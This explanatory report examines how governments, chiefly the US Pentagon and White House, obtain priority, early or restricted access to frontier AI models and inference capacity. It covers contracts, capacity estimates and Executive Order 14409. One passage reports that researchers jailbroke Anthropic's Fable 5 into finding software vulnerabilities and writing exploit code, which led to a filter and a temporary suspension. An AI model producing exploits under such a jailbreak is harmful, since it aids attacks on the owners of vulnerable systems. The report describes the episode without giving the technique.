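# Government priority access to and requisition of frontier AI inference capacity

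## What inference capacity is and what it means for a government to come first

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI build the most capable AI models and sell access to businesses, individuals and governments. Developers first make a model through training. Running the trained model to do work is called inference, which requires specialized chips, memory and a lot of electricity. Together these determine inference capacity, the amount of model work the machines can do in a given time.

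In 2026, demand for the strongest models has at times exceeded capacity. A government that depends on these models for defense, intelligence or office work can then wait its turn, pay to move up, or use its legal powers to go first. Most of those powers are older than AI. The best-known American one, the Defense Production Act (DPA), dates from 1950 and lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

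### Why serving one user takes capacity from another

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and it processes text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes how a model answers a request. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store the intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache. In the second stage, decode, the chips produce the answer one token at a time, reading the weights and the cache from memory again for each token. Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips.

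Reading 500 gigabytes to write one token for one person would be absurdly wasteful, so operators serve many users in the same pass. This gives capacity an odd shape. Up to a point an extra user costs almost nothing, because the chips have to read the weights anyway. For requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out, Epoch AI's simplified model gives the time to serve a batch of *B* users as

time = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds.

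Reading the weights a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, whether the rack serves one user or eight hundred. The 1.5*B* is the time spent on arithmetic, which grows with every user. The two expressions are equal at about 870 users. With 100 users, the rack gives each of them a thousand tokens in 0.92 seconds, or roughly 109,000 tokens a second in total. With 870 users, it takes 1.3 seconds, and the total rises to about 667,000 tokens a second. With 1,740 users, the total is the same and each answer takes twice as long. Above about 870 users, giving one user more tokens per second therefore means giving the others fewer.

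Real racks perform worse than this. When Epoch AI calibrated the model against measured runs, the estimated output of a rack fell from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Longer inputs also lower the limit, to about 130 users with inputs of 25,000 tokens. Agents (AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) typically have long inputs, so agent work fills a rack much sooner than chat does.

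A developer can eventually add more chips, but they need power, buildings and grid connections. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years. Over a few months, then, a developer can make room for a large new customer only by reassigning machines already in use, either from other customers or from its own research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and research, including training. A developer that takes machines from research must accept a slower start on its next model.

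### How to measure capacity

The most direct unit of inference capacity is tokens per second, but a figure in tokens means little unless one knows the model and the length of the requests. Epoch AI estimated what the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000, and 500 million at 128,000.

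The other unit is the number of agents that can run at once, which is more natural for a ministry that plans by headcount. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count one continuously running session of a model as one agent. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, since that memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They then estimated how many chips the memory could supply and multiplied by the number of agents per chip. The hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best models, with as many weekly working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, it could run about 1.9 billion agents. These figures are upper limits that count hours without measuring the quality of the work, and data center delays could keep much of the hardware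 out of use.

The number of agents a system can support also depends on how fast each one must run. AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, counts the agents a system can sustain at a required speed, with tiers from 20 to 180 tokens a second, according to the news site Forkast. Nvidia's results, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, show 57.5 agents per GB300 chip against 1.4 on the older H200. Nvidia had an incentive to pick a flattering comparison, but a gap that large still means that the number of chips alone is a poor guide to how much work they can do.

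### How a shortage shows itself

Slow answers and queues are the clearest signs of short inference capacity, because a rack of chips can handle only so many requests at once. Developers mostly try to prevent them by rationing use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours and rewarded use at quiet times. OpenAI dropped a five-hour usage cap for some paying subscribers in the summer of 2026 and brought it back in late August, according to *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a round-up of user complaints on The AI Downside, a blog critical of the industry.

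The analyst Nick Patience cites a survey by the research firm Futurum, which found in November 2026 that 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude had work slowed or blocked by limits in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. The question did not distinguish between rate limits, capacity caps and plan allowances. Some of those companies had presumably just bought too small a plan, so the gap between the developers is more informative than the individual percentages.

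Prices are another sign, since a developer short of chips can charge more for its largest model and leave smaller customers to use cheaper ones. The hardest sign to interpret is a model that most customers cannot use. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 to "a limited set of organizations", according to The AI Downside's *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026). A restricted launch may come from a lack of chips, worry about misuse, or a wish to test with a few customers first, and these look the same from outside.

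### Why fast growth in supply leaves room for shortage

Two Epoch AI measurements from the autumn of 2026 describe the growth of supply, and they measure different things. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, looked at the flow of new chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The underlying data come from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains how the group converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, an older chip that serves as the yardstick, by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI calls them statistically insignificant and possibly a lull between chip generations: Nvidia had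 not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. (The stock of all AI chips is a separate matter. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, has it growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.)

A chip's peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to its inference capacity, because while generating output (decode) the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Li therefore built an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). In November, Li applied the index to the chip sales data and found that the capacity of all chips sold to date to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

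Supply growth of 4.6-fold a year may not prevent a shortage, because demand is growing too. By the figures in Epoch AI's May article, the number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If supply and demand kept growing at these rates, a market in balance today would have demand a little over twice supply in a year at the same price. The tenfold figure is a rough measure of demand because it mixes small models with large ones and short search summaries with long agent sessions. The same article found that Blackwell chips alone could serve all the world's current tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6 if requests were short or of medium length. There is therefore no general shortage of AI, but Epoch AI expects capacity for long-context work on large models to run short. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers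 at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, and the Blackwell chips could deliver 500 million at the longest inputs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reported in November 2026 that demand for chips still exceeded supply.

Most of the world's inference capacity is also unavailable to the newest model, because a closed model can run only on chips that its developer owns or rents, or that a licensed cloud company runs. This is the limit that matters most for government access. At the end of 2025 Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s and OpenAI about 1.7 million, by Epoch AI's median estimates, when the world total was above 15 million. Research takes a large part of the developers' capacity, and older models and existing customers take more. The newest model also tends to need more computing per token.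 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6 in the spring of 2026, though some of that gap is profit margin.

Spending more money does not quickly add computing capacity. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Patience reports that the company's filing for a stock market listing shows about $895 billion in commitments to buy more. But one supplier, with a contract worth $34.9 billion, has missed a lease deadline, and a commitment of up to $44.6 billion with another depends on financing that nobody has found yet.

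However, no given level of AI ability stays scarce. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. In cyber operations, a field of obvious interest to governments, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) trail closed ones by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Li and Bye also leave open the possibility of a glut of agents if demand does not keep up with the supply of chips. A government that can wait half a year may therefore get something equivalent without any special claim. The forms of claim described below matter to governments that cannot wait or that fear a rival will move sooner.

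### The forms of state claim, in order of force

| Form | What the government does | What choice the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Buys the use of a model by contract, as other customers do | It can refuse, and it sets its price and its usage policy |
| Early access | Uses a model before other customers or the public may | It can refuse, where the access rests on agreement |
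| Priority order | Orders a supplier to fill the government's order ahead of others | It must accept, within limits set by law, and receives payment |
| Allocation | Decides what share of capacity goes to which users, itself or others | It sells to the users, and in the shares, that the government sets |
| Imposed terms | Makes a developer serve it on conditions the developer has rejected | It can comply, or contest the demand and bear the consequences |
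| Requisition | Takes property, or the use of it, normally with compensation | It can dispute the taking or the sum |
| Nationalization | Takes ownership or lasting control of a company or project | Its former owners can seek compensation |

A usage policy is a developer's rules on what customers may do with its models, such as a ban on certain military uses. The contracts that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) signed with frontier developers in 2025 belong in the top row.

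The ranking roughly follows how much of the decision stays with the developer. Early access ranks above purchase because it puts other customers behind the government, although a developer may offer it willingly. Terms imposed on a company's main product could hurt the company far more than the requisition of a few idle servers. A government can also combine rows, since a priority order sets when the developer must deliver but may leave the usage policy unchanged.

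The table omits priority access because it is a result that a government can reach by more than one of these routes. Priority access is a right to be served before other customers when capacity cannot serve everyone. It makes no difference when there is spare capacity, as on a rack with room for 870 users and only 300 on it.

### Order, quantity and terms

When people say that a government "gets AI first", they may mean that it is ahead in line, that it receives a large share, or that it decides what the model may do. A government can have one of these without the others. An agency at the head of the queue that runs nine sessions on a rack serving 870 users takes about 1% of the rack's capacity, too little for anyone else to notice. An agency that reserves a tenth of a developer's machines for a year has a great deal of capacity, but it may get each new model on the same day as everyone else.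 In both cases, the usage policy may still forbid the task the agency wants the model to do.

The amount of capacity a government would need is the least discussed aspect of priority access and the easiest to estimate. At Nvidia's rate of 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GB300 chip, running 100,000 agents around the clock would take about 1,700 chips. Li and Bye's totals imply that the same hardware can run between ten and sixty times fewer agents with the best models, which raises the need to between 20,000 and 100,000 chips. That is at most about 3% of the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, but it would be a much larger share of one developer's fleet, which is the relevant supply for a closed model. These figures are crude, but they suggest that a government could run 100,000 agents without causing a global shortage of AI, though it could still displace many of a particular company's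 customers.

An agency that pays for a faster service tier is making an ordinary purchase. It gets priority access only if the contract promises to serve that tier first when the machines are full, not just to be fast in normal hours. Even then, the agency comes first as a paying customer, and a bank can buy the same place. Buying speed can also, in effect, mean buying many more chips, because one way to provide faster answers is to run smaller batches. By Epoch AI's formula, a rack with 100 users answers about 40% faster than one with 870 but produces only a sixth as much output in total.

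An agency that sees a model 30 days before release but runs few queries has early access but very little capacity. It does not have priority access in the sense used here, because there is no queue to jump during those 30 days, and it may have to wait like any other customer once the model is released. It does learn what the model can do a month before its adversaries can try it. Other customers lose nothing if the developer would have waited those 30 days anyway, but they all lose a month of use if it delays the release for the agency, however few queries the agency runs.

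When an agency runs a copy of a model on its own servers, commercial users cannot slow it down, and it does not displace them at the developer's data center. The weights are easy to copy (500 gigabytes for a model like Kimi K2.6), so the agency is limited by the number of chips it owns and the power to run them. It now bids against the developers themselves for chips. The terms of use are harder to classify, because the license may still carry the usage policy, but a developer that cannot see the queries has few ways to enforce it. The developer's main leverage is its ability to withhold the next version of the model. The arrangement is still an ordinary purchase if the developer sold the copy, but it is requisition if the state compelled the handover, even though the servers and the file are the same.

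## Buying access: the 2025 defense contracts and what followed

The Pentagon has so far obtained frontier models mainly by paying for them. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which led to its later deals for classified and office use. No law forced any of the four companies to sign, so the agreements are a fair guide to how much priority access a government can get with money alone.

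### Four awards of up to $200 million each

OpenAI received the first award, which the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name for itself) listed in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). OpenAI would develop prototypes of frontier AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office and administrative work. The notice gives a value of $200 million and an estimated completion date of July 2026. On July 14, according to the Department of War, Anthropic received an agreement of the same form and value, as did Google and xAI.

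The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made all four awards. Its announcement, CDAO (2025), describes their purpose as building "agentic AI workflows", or sequences of tasks carried out by AI agents, for combat, intelligence and administration. xAI seems to have contracted through a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduces the notice of that company's award, and its agreement number is consecutive with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the other three recipients.

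All four are other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses to fund research and prototypes. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) describes them as legally binding but free of some of the regulations that govern traditional contracts. That freedom suits a buyer who does not yet know what the product will be, but it also makes the deals hard to track from outside. Journalist Jack Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* explains that agencies do not have to report such agreements on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard procurement rules. The notices also describe the agreements as "fixed amount", meaning the parties settle the payment in advance, so a developer whose computing costs ran over would normally have to absorb the excess.

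The $200 million is a ceiling. At signing, the Pentagon legally committed only $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of that amount, according to its own notice. The same figure appears for Anthropic in HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a page from a service that compiles procurement records, for Google in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), and in AIQ Phase's notice. Of the headline total of $800 million, the Pentagon therefore initially committed just under $8 million.

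According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the end date of OpenAI's agreement has moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and by March 31, 2026 the Pentagon had committed $1,999,999, one dollar more than at the start. These changes have weakened a contrast that Breaking Defense (2025), a trade publication, drew in June 2025 between OpenAI's award, which was due to end in a year, and the Pentagon's other big technology contracts, which often run for many years and guarantee only a small part of the advertised sum. Anthropic's agreement was set at two years from the beginning, according to the company's announcement at the time. The Pentagon may have paid for later work under other agreements, so the record gives only a minimum for its spending with OpenAI.

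Even the full ceiling would buy little capacity. Josh You's figures imply that Anthropic spent roughly $2.5 billion on computing in the summer of 2025, a quarter of what it spent a year later. At the 2025 rate, $200 million covers about a week of Anthropic's computing, and the $2 million that the Pentagon committed covers less than two hours. The developers also didn't need the money. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) reports that OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of $10 billion and had just raised $40 billion from investors. A customer this small has no commercial claim to priority, so if the Pentagon got special treatment, it was for some reason other than what it paid.

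### What the released contract papers cover

Part of what the Pentagon was buying became public in September 2026, after The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the four agreements and their amendments.

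The pages deal more with people and information than with software. All four developers agreed to provide their best language models and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. They also promised to brief it on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. In return, they could receive test data for military uses and briefings on missions, threats and the Pentagon's plans for AI. Their engineers and policy staff would join officials in tabletop exercises, where participants play through a scenario. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

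The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of their next models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Ordinary customers learn what a new model can do when it is released, or perhaps a little earlier under a confidentiality agreement. If the developers are candid, these forecasts could be more useful to a defense ministry than a faster connection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that they are. She told Biddle that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have stressed the dangers that suit the companies.

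Later versions of the agreements add items to the list of what the developers must deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. One unredacted item, in a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003, has caused a dispute. It covers testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the text defines as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI and the government signed a document on February 6, 2026 accepting a version labeled P00003. OpenAI says that it had rejected the phrase "minimal refusal rates" and that the released text was an earlier draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

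OpenAI may well be right about the draft. The next version, dated February 27, has the same Mission Models heading, but the government redacted everything under it, so outsiders cannot check what OpenAI finally agreed to build. The rest of the release also calls for caution, because The Intercept had asked for only final, signed documents, and nothing it received was labeled a draft.

The Intercept's two articles on the papers mention no terms on capacity, computing costs, priority over other customers, or service levels (promised speed or availability, usually with a penalty if the supplier misses it). A priority clause could still be in the redacted text. One of the two grounds for the redactions was corporate confidentiality, which would cover prices and technical commitments, where such a clause would probably appear. The clause could also be in the papers for Google's and xAI's work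 on classified networks, which the government had not released by September, or in a contract with whichever cloud company runs the model.

The absence of a published clause is therefore weak evidence that the government did not buy priority access, but the size of the first payment also suggests this. A first payment of $2 million is plausible for a prototype that a few teams try out and that needs little capacity, but it would be remarkably low for priority over every bank and software company.

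### From prototypes to classified networks

Capacity matters more once thousands of people rely on a model for daily work. In early 2026, Claude was the only model from the four developers that the Pentagon used in classified work, through a partnership with the data company Palantir. After Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude, the Pentagon quickly reached agreements with the other three developers.

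OpenAI signed a deal on February 27 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". The next day, the company wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field, and that OpenAI operates and updates the safety filters around them. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the models. According to Biddle, the amended contract allows these engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region.

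The contract permits "all lawful purposes", subject to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that refer to existing law and policy. On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI added a stricter ban on surveilling Americans, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that nobody had formally signed the new language. The update also bars intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, from using the service without a new agreement.

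OpenAI thus kept a good deal of control for a military supplier, and the contract has the features of an ordinary purchase. OpenAI decides on the filters, can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, and has a say in which agencies get access. Because the service is cloud-only, the Pentagon does not hold the model's weights.

In May 2026 the Pentagon added suppliers for its classified AI work. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists the new partners as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The group includes model developers, a chip designer and companies that run data centers. Their agreements cover secure networks at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for classified data in the cloud, and Impact Level 7, which is for top secret and other highly sensitive material. When the Pentagon announced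 the deals, it was unclear whether every company already had permission to operate on those networks.

These security levels affect the queue even if the contracts don't mention it. Officials may send classified data only to machines with the right authorization, so the supply for classified work is limited to the chips in authorized data centers. If the cloud company has set those machines aside for the government, a surge in commercial demand should not slow them down. But if a crisis multiplies the number of Pentagon analysts using the model, their requests cannot move to the much larger commercial fleet. Even a right to go ahead of every commercial customer would not help until someone had installed and authorized more chips.

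The Pentagon announced that the eight companies would "provide resources" to deploy their products on both levels. That could mean chips, staff, software licenses or some mix of them. Nobody has published a chip count or token rate for any of the eight agreements, so it is impossible to say how many analysts or agents the classified networks could support at once.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, explained the deals by saying it was irresponsible to depend on one partner. In September he added that any single developer might fall behind the others. Having several suppliers also lets an agency send work elsewhere when one developer is at capacity, though this helps less if the whole industry runs short at the same time. Open models, which were part of Michael's plan, are another option because the Pentagon can run them on any authorized machine without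 asking the developer for capacity.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the agreements as "long overdue". She thought they would give Pentagon staff the same capabilities civilians already have in everyday life. Her comment describes the government catching up with the public rather than getting priority over it.

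### GenAI.mil and the limits on its users

Most Pentagon staff do not work on classified networks all day. For them, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, a website where more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models on sensitive but unclassified data. It began with Google's Gemini, and officials said other models would soon follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models arrived on August 31, 2026, almost nine months after the site opened. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks, and the Pentagon promised further features "over time".

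Security approval probably explains part of the delay. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, describes a Pentagon memo of January 2026 that calls for faster authorization of AI systems. Under new purchasing criteria planned in the memo, the Pentagon would get the latest version of a model within 30 days of its public release. That target is ambitious for a department that waited most of a year for ChatGPT, but it would not give the Pentagon priority over other customers, who could have the model up to a month earlier.

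The platform has had many users but little use per person. By May 2026, according to the Pentagon, 1.3 million people had used it and had sent tens of millions of prompts in five months. Even 100 million prompts would come to only three or four per person per week. If each prompt needed 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 could answer all of them in about three days, by Epoch AI's calibrated estimate. Gemini may need several times as much computing per answer, and demand peaks during office hours. Still, the Pentagon did not need to displace other customers to meet demand on this scale.

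Usage is low partly because the platform limits what people can do. In September 2026 an unnamed US official, cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), described paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil offers no API access, which would let other programs send requests to a model. Without it, people have to type or paste their work into a chat window. The official also could not build agents or use the model inside an email inbox.

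This is one anonymous person's experience, and it seems to conflict with other evidence. The Pentagon said in May that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", and in July a GenAI.mil team was in Hawaii teaching sailors to build them. The two accounts may mean different things by "agent". On the platform, it could be a saved set of instructions for filling in a form, whereas the official wanted software that could work through an inbox unsupervised. Some users may also have tools that others lack. In either case, the official's complaint was about government networks and permissions, so the official would still have had to paste text into a window even if Google had given the Pentagon priority over all its other customers.

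If the Pentagon removes those limits, its needs could grow very quickly. Running one agent around the clock for each of the 1.3 million users would take about 23,000 GB300 chips with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at Nvidia's rate, and roughly 230,000 to 1.4 million with the best models. The real figure would be lower, because few users have enough work to keep an agent busy all night. But the Pentagon would then be competing with other customers for a large part of a developer's machines, and a priority clause would matter much more than it did in the first year of GenAI.mil.

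### What the Pentagon gets that a large company does not

Any customer with enough money can buy much of what the Pentagon has bought. A bank, for example, can negotiate a discount, pay for a developer's engineers to work in its offices, and reserve machines for its own use. The Pentagon's deals also include the exchange of secret information, forecasts of coming models, and the installation of models on classified networks, none of which a bank could easily get.

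The Pentagon has also had some success in changing how models behave. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" clause for GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI also accepted the clause but offered the standard ChatGPT with its usual safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI had still insisted that every military use comply with its usage policies. Within a year, the Pentagon had obtained better terms of use from several developers, but as far as outsiders can tell, its priority for inference capacity had not changed.

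Civilian agencies have obtained good prices. OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (September 2026) that federal, state, local and tribal governments would pay half price for usage and no license fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. For 1.3 million users, the number on GenAI.mil, the waived fee would total $234 million a year, more than the ceiling of a 2025 prototype award. GSA, the agency that buys for the rest of the federal government, says agencies will have stable prices for more than two years under the arrangement.

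A discount could weaken an agency's position in a shortage. When a developer's machines are full, every token it sells to the government at a discount is one it could have sold to a company at full price. The developer might serve the government first anyway, out of patriotism or because it wants larger contracts and friendly regulators later. Those motives may be the most valuable advantage a government has as a customer, but priority given for those reasons is a favor that the developer can withdraw when its own business is under strain.

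A government that wanted more certainty could pay to reserve machines in advance or buy its own computers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, puts military spending on data centers and computing at up to $9 billion. Without reserved machines or its own computers, an agency stuck in a queue can, like any other customer, complain, claim whatever compensation its contract provides, or switch suppliers.

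## Early access to new models and influence over who gets them next

Most of the models the Pentagon bought in 2025 and 2026 were already public. In June 2026 the White House set out for the government to get first access to the models it considered most dangerous and help decide who would get them next.

Early access of this kind takes very little capacity from anyone else. On the earlier estimates for the best models, a government team running 1,000 agents around the clock for 30 days on a model that nobody else can use yet would need between 200 and 1,000 chips, or at most 14 racks. The developer could have used those chips to serve customers of its older models, so those customers do lose a little capacity. Any delay to the new model's release matters more to other customers than this loss.

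Early government access to new models predates the White House's plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after their release. Those agreements covered only two developers and gave the government no say in who else got a model.

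### What Executive Order 14409 offers the government

Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, prompted the push for broader early access. In April 2026 Anthropic shared it with a limited group of organizations through the invitation-only Project Glasswing and warned that wider distribution was too risky. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 that would have given federal agencies and defenders of critical infrastructure up to 90 days of early access to such models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), the White House withdrew the order hours before the signing, reportedly because of objections that it could slow American developers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, cut the 90 days to 30.

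Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the criteria are secret. The threshold covers only cyber skills, so a model that could replace most office workers but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, even if the government badly wanted to use it.

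The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. They can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to select those partners, who get the model before the public does. The order's stated aims for the partners' early access are secure innovation and stronger protection for critical infrastructure.

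The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. The government's lead over an ordinary customer could therefore be much longer than a month, because the order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. The order also does not address capacity, so an agency that finds the model useful during its 30 days gains no right to run it at any particular scale or speed afterwards. The closest provision is an instruction in section 2 to "facilitate access" to covered models, where appropriate, for agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks.

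Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not remove powers that officials hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue under 3(c).

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

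Ten days after the signing, the government used one of those other powers. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government directed the company on June 12 to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all users. Its other models stayed available.

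The directive relied on export control law, which the Commerce Department administers and which can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that the directive cited concerns over "emerging and foundational technologies", a category Congress wrote into the export control statute in 2018. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

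The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders can easily check it.

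Within days, more than 30 people from industry and academia signed a letter asking the administration to restore access to the model, citing international competition and the need to patch network vulnerabilities (Kelley, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*, June 16, 2026). The second argument is awkward for the government because the directive, even if it was meant to keep a dangerous tool out of foreign hands, also kept the model for two weeks from American companies that had been using it to find vulnerabilities in their own systems.

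There is little sign that the letter determined the outcome. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5, which the public had used for three days before losing access for nineteen, returned the next day.

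None of this gave the government more computing power or earlier access to models. As far as published accounts show, American agencies lost the two models along with everyone else. But the episode showed other developers that officials could remove a finished commercial product from the market in an afternoon.

### How the framework has worked

In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The release began with 20 partners, and Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI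 described the arrangement as voluntary but said it would have preferred a different kind of release.

The preview of GPT-5.6 for chosen partners began on June 26. Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, while OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer their questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the model was released to the public on July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases are entirely up to the companies.

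The framework did not exist by then. The White House finished it by the August deadline but declined to publish it, and an official said the government did not have to publicize it just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Even the companies that attended the briefing in early August could not photograph the text and have had to work from memory.

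The known details come from people briefed on the framework, who told Axios that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with restricted access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would carry out the review, and they encouraged developers to submit models as close to launch as possible. Submitting that late makes the delay more expensive, because a launch-ready model earns nothing while it waits for officials. A developer could share an earlier version without losing time, since it would still be working on the model.

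In September, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models, or exactly which models counted. One source described the definition as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". Smaller developers and makers of open models fear that "government-approved" will become a selling point for the largest companies' closed models, according to Fortune (2026).

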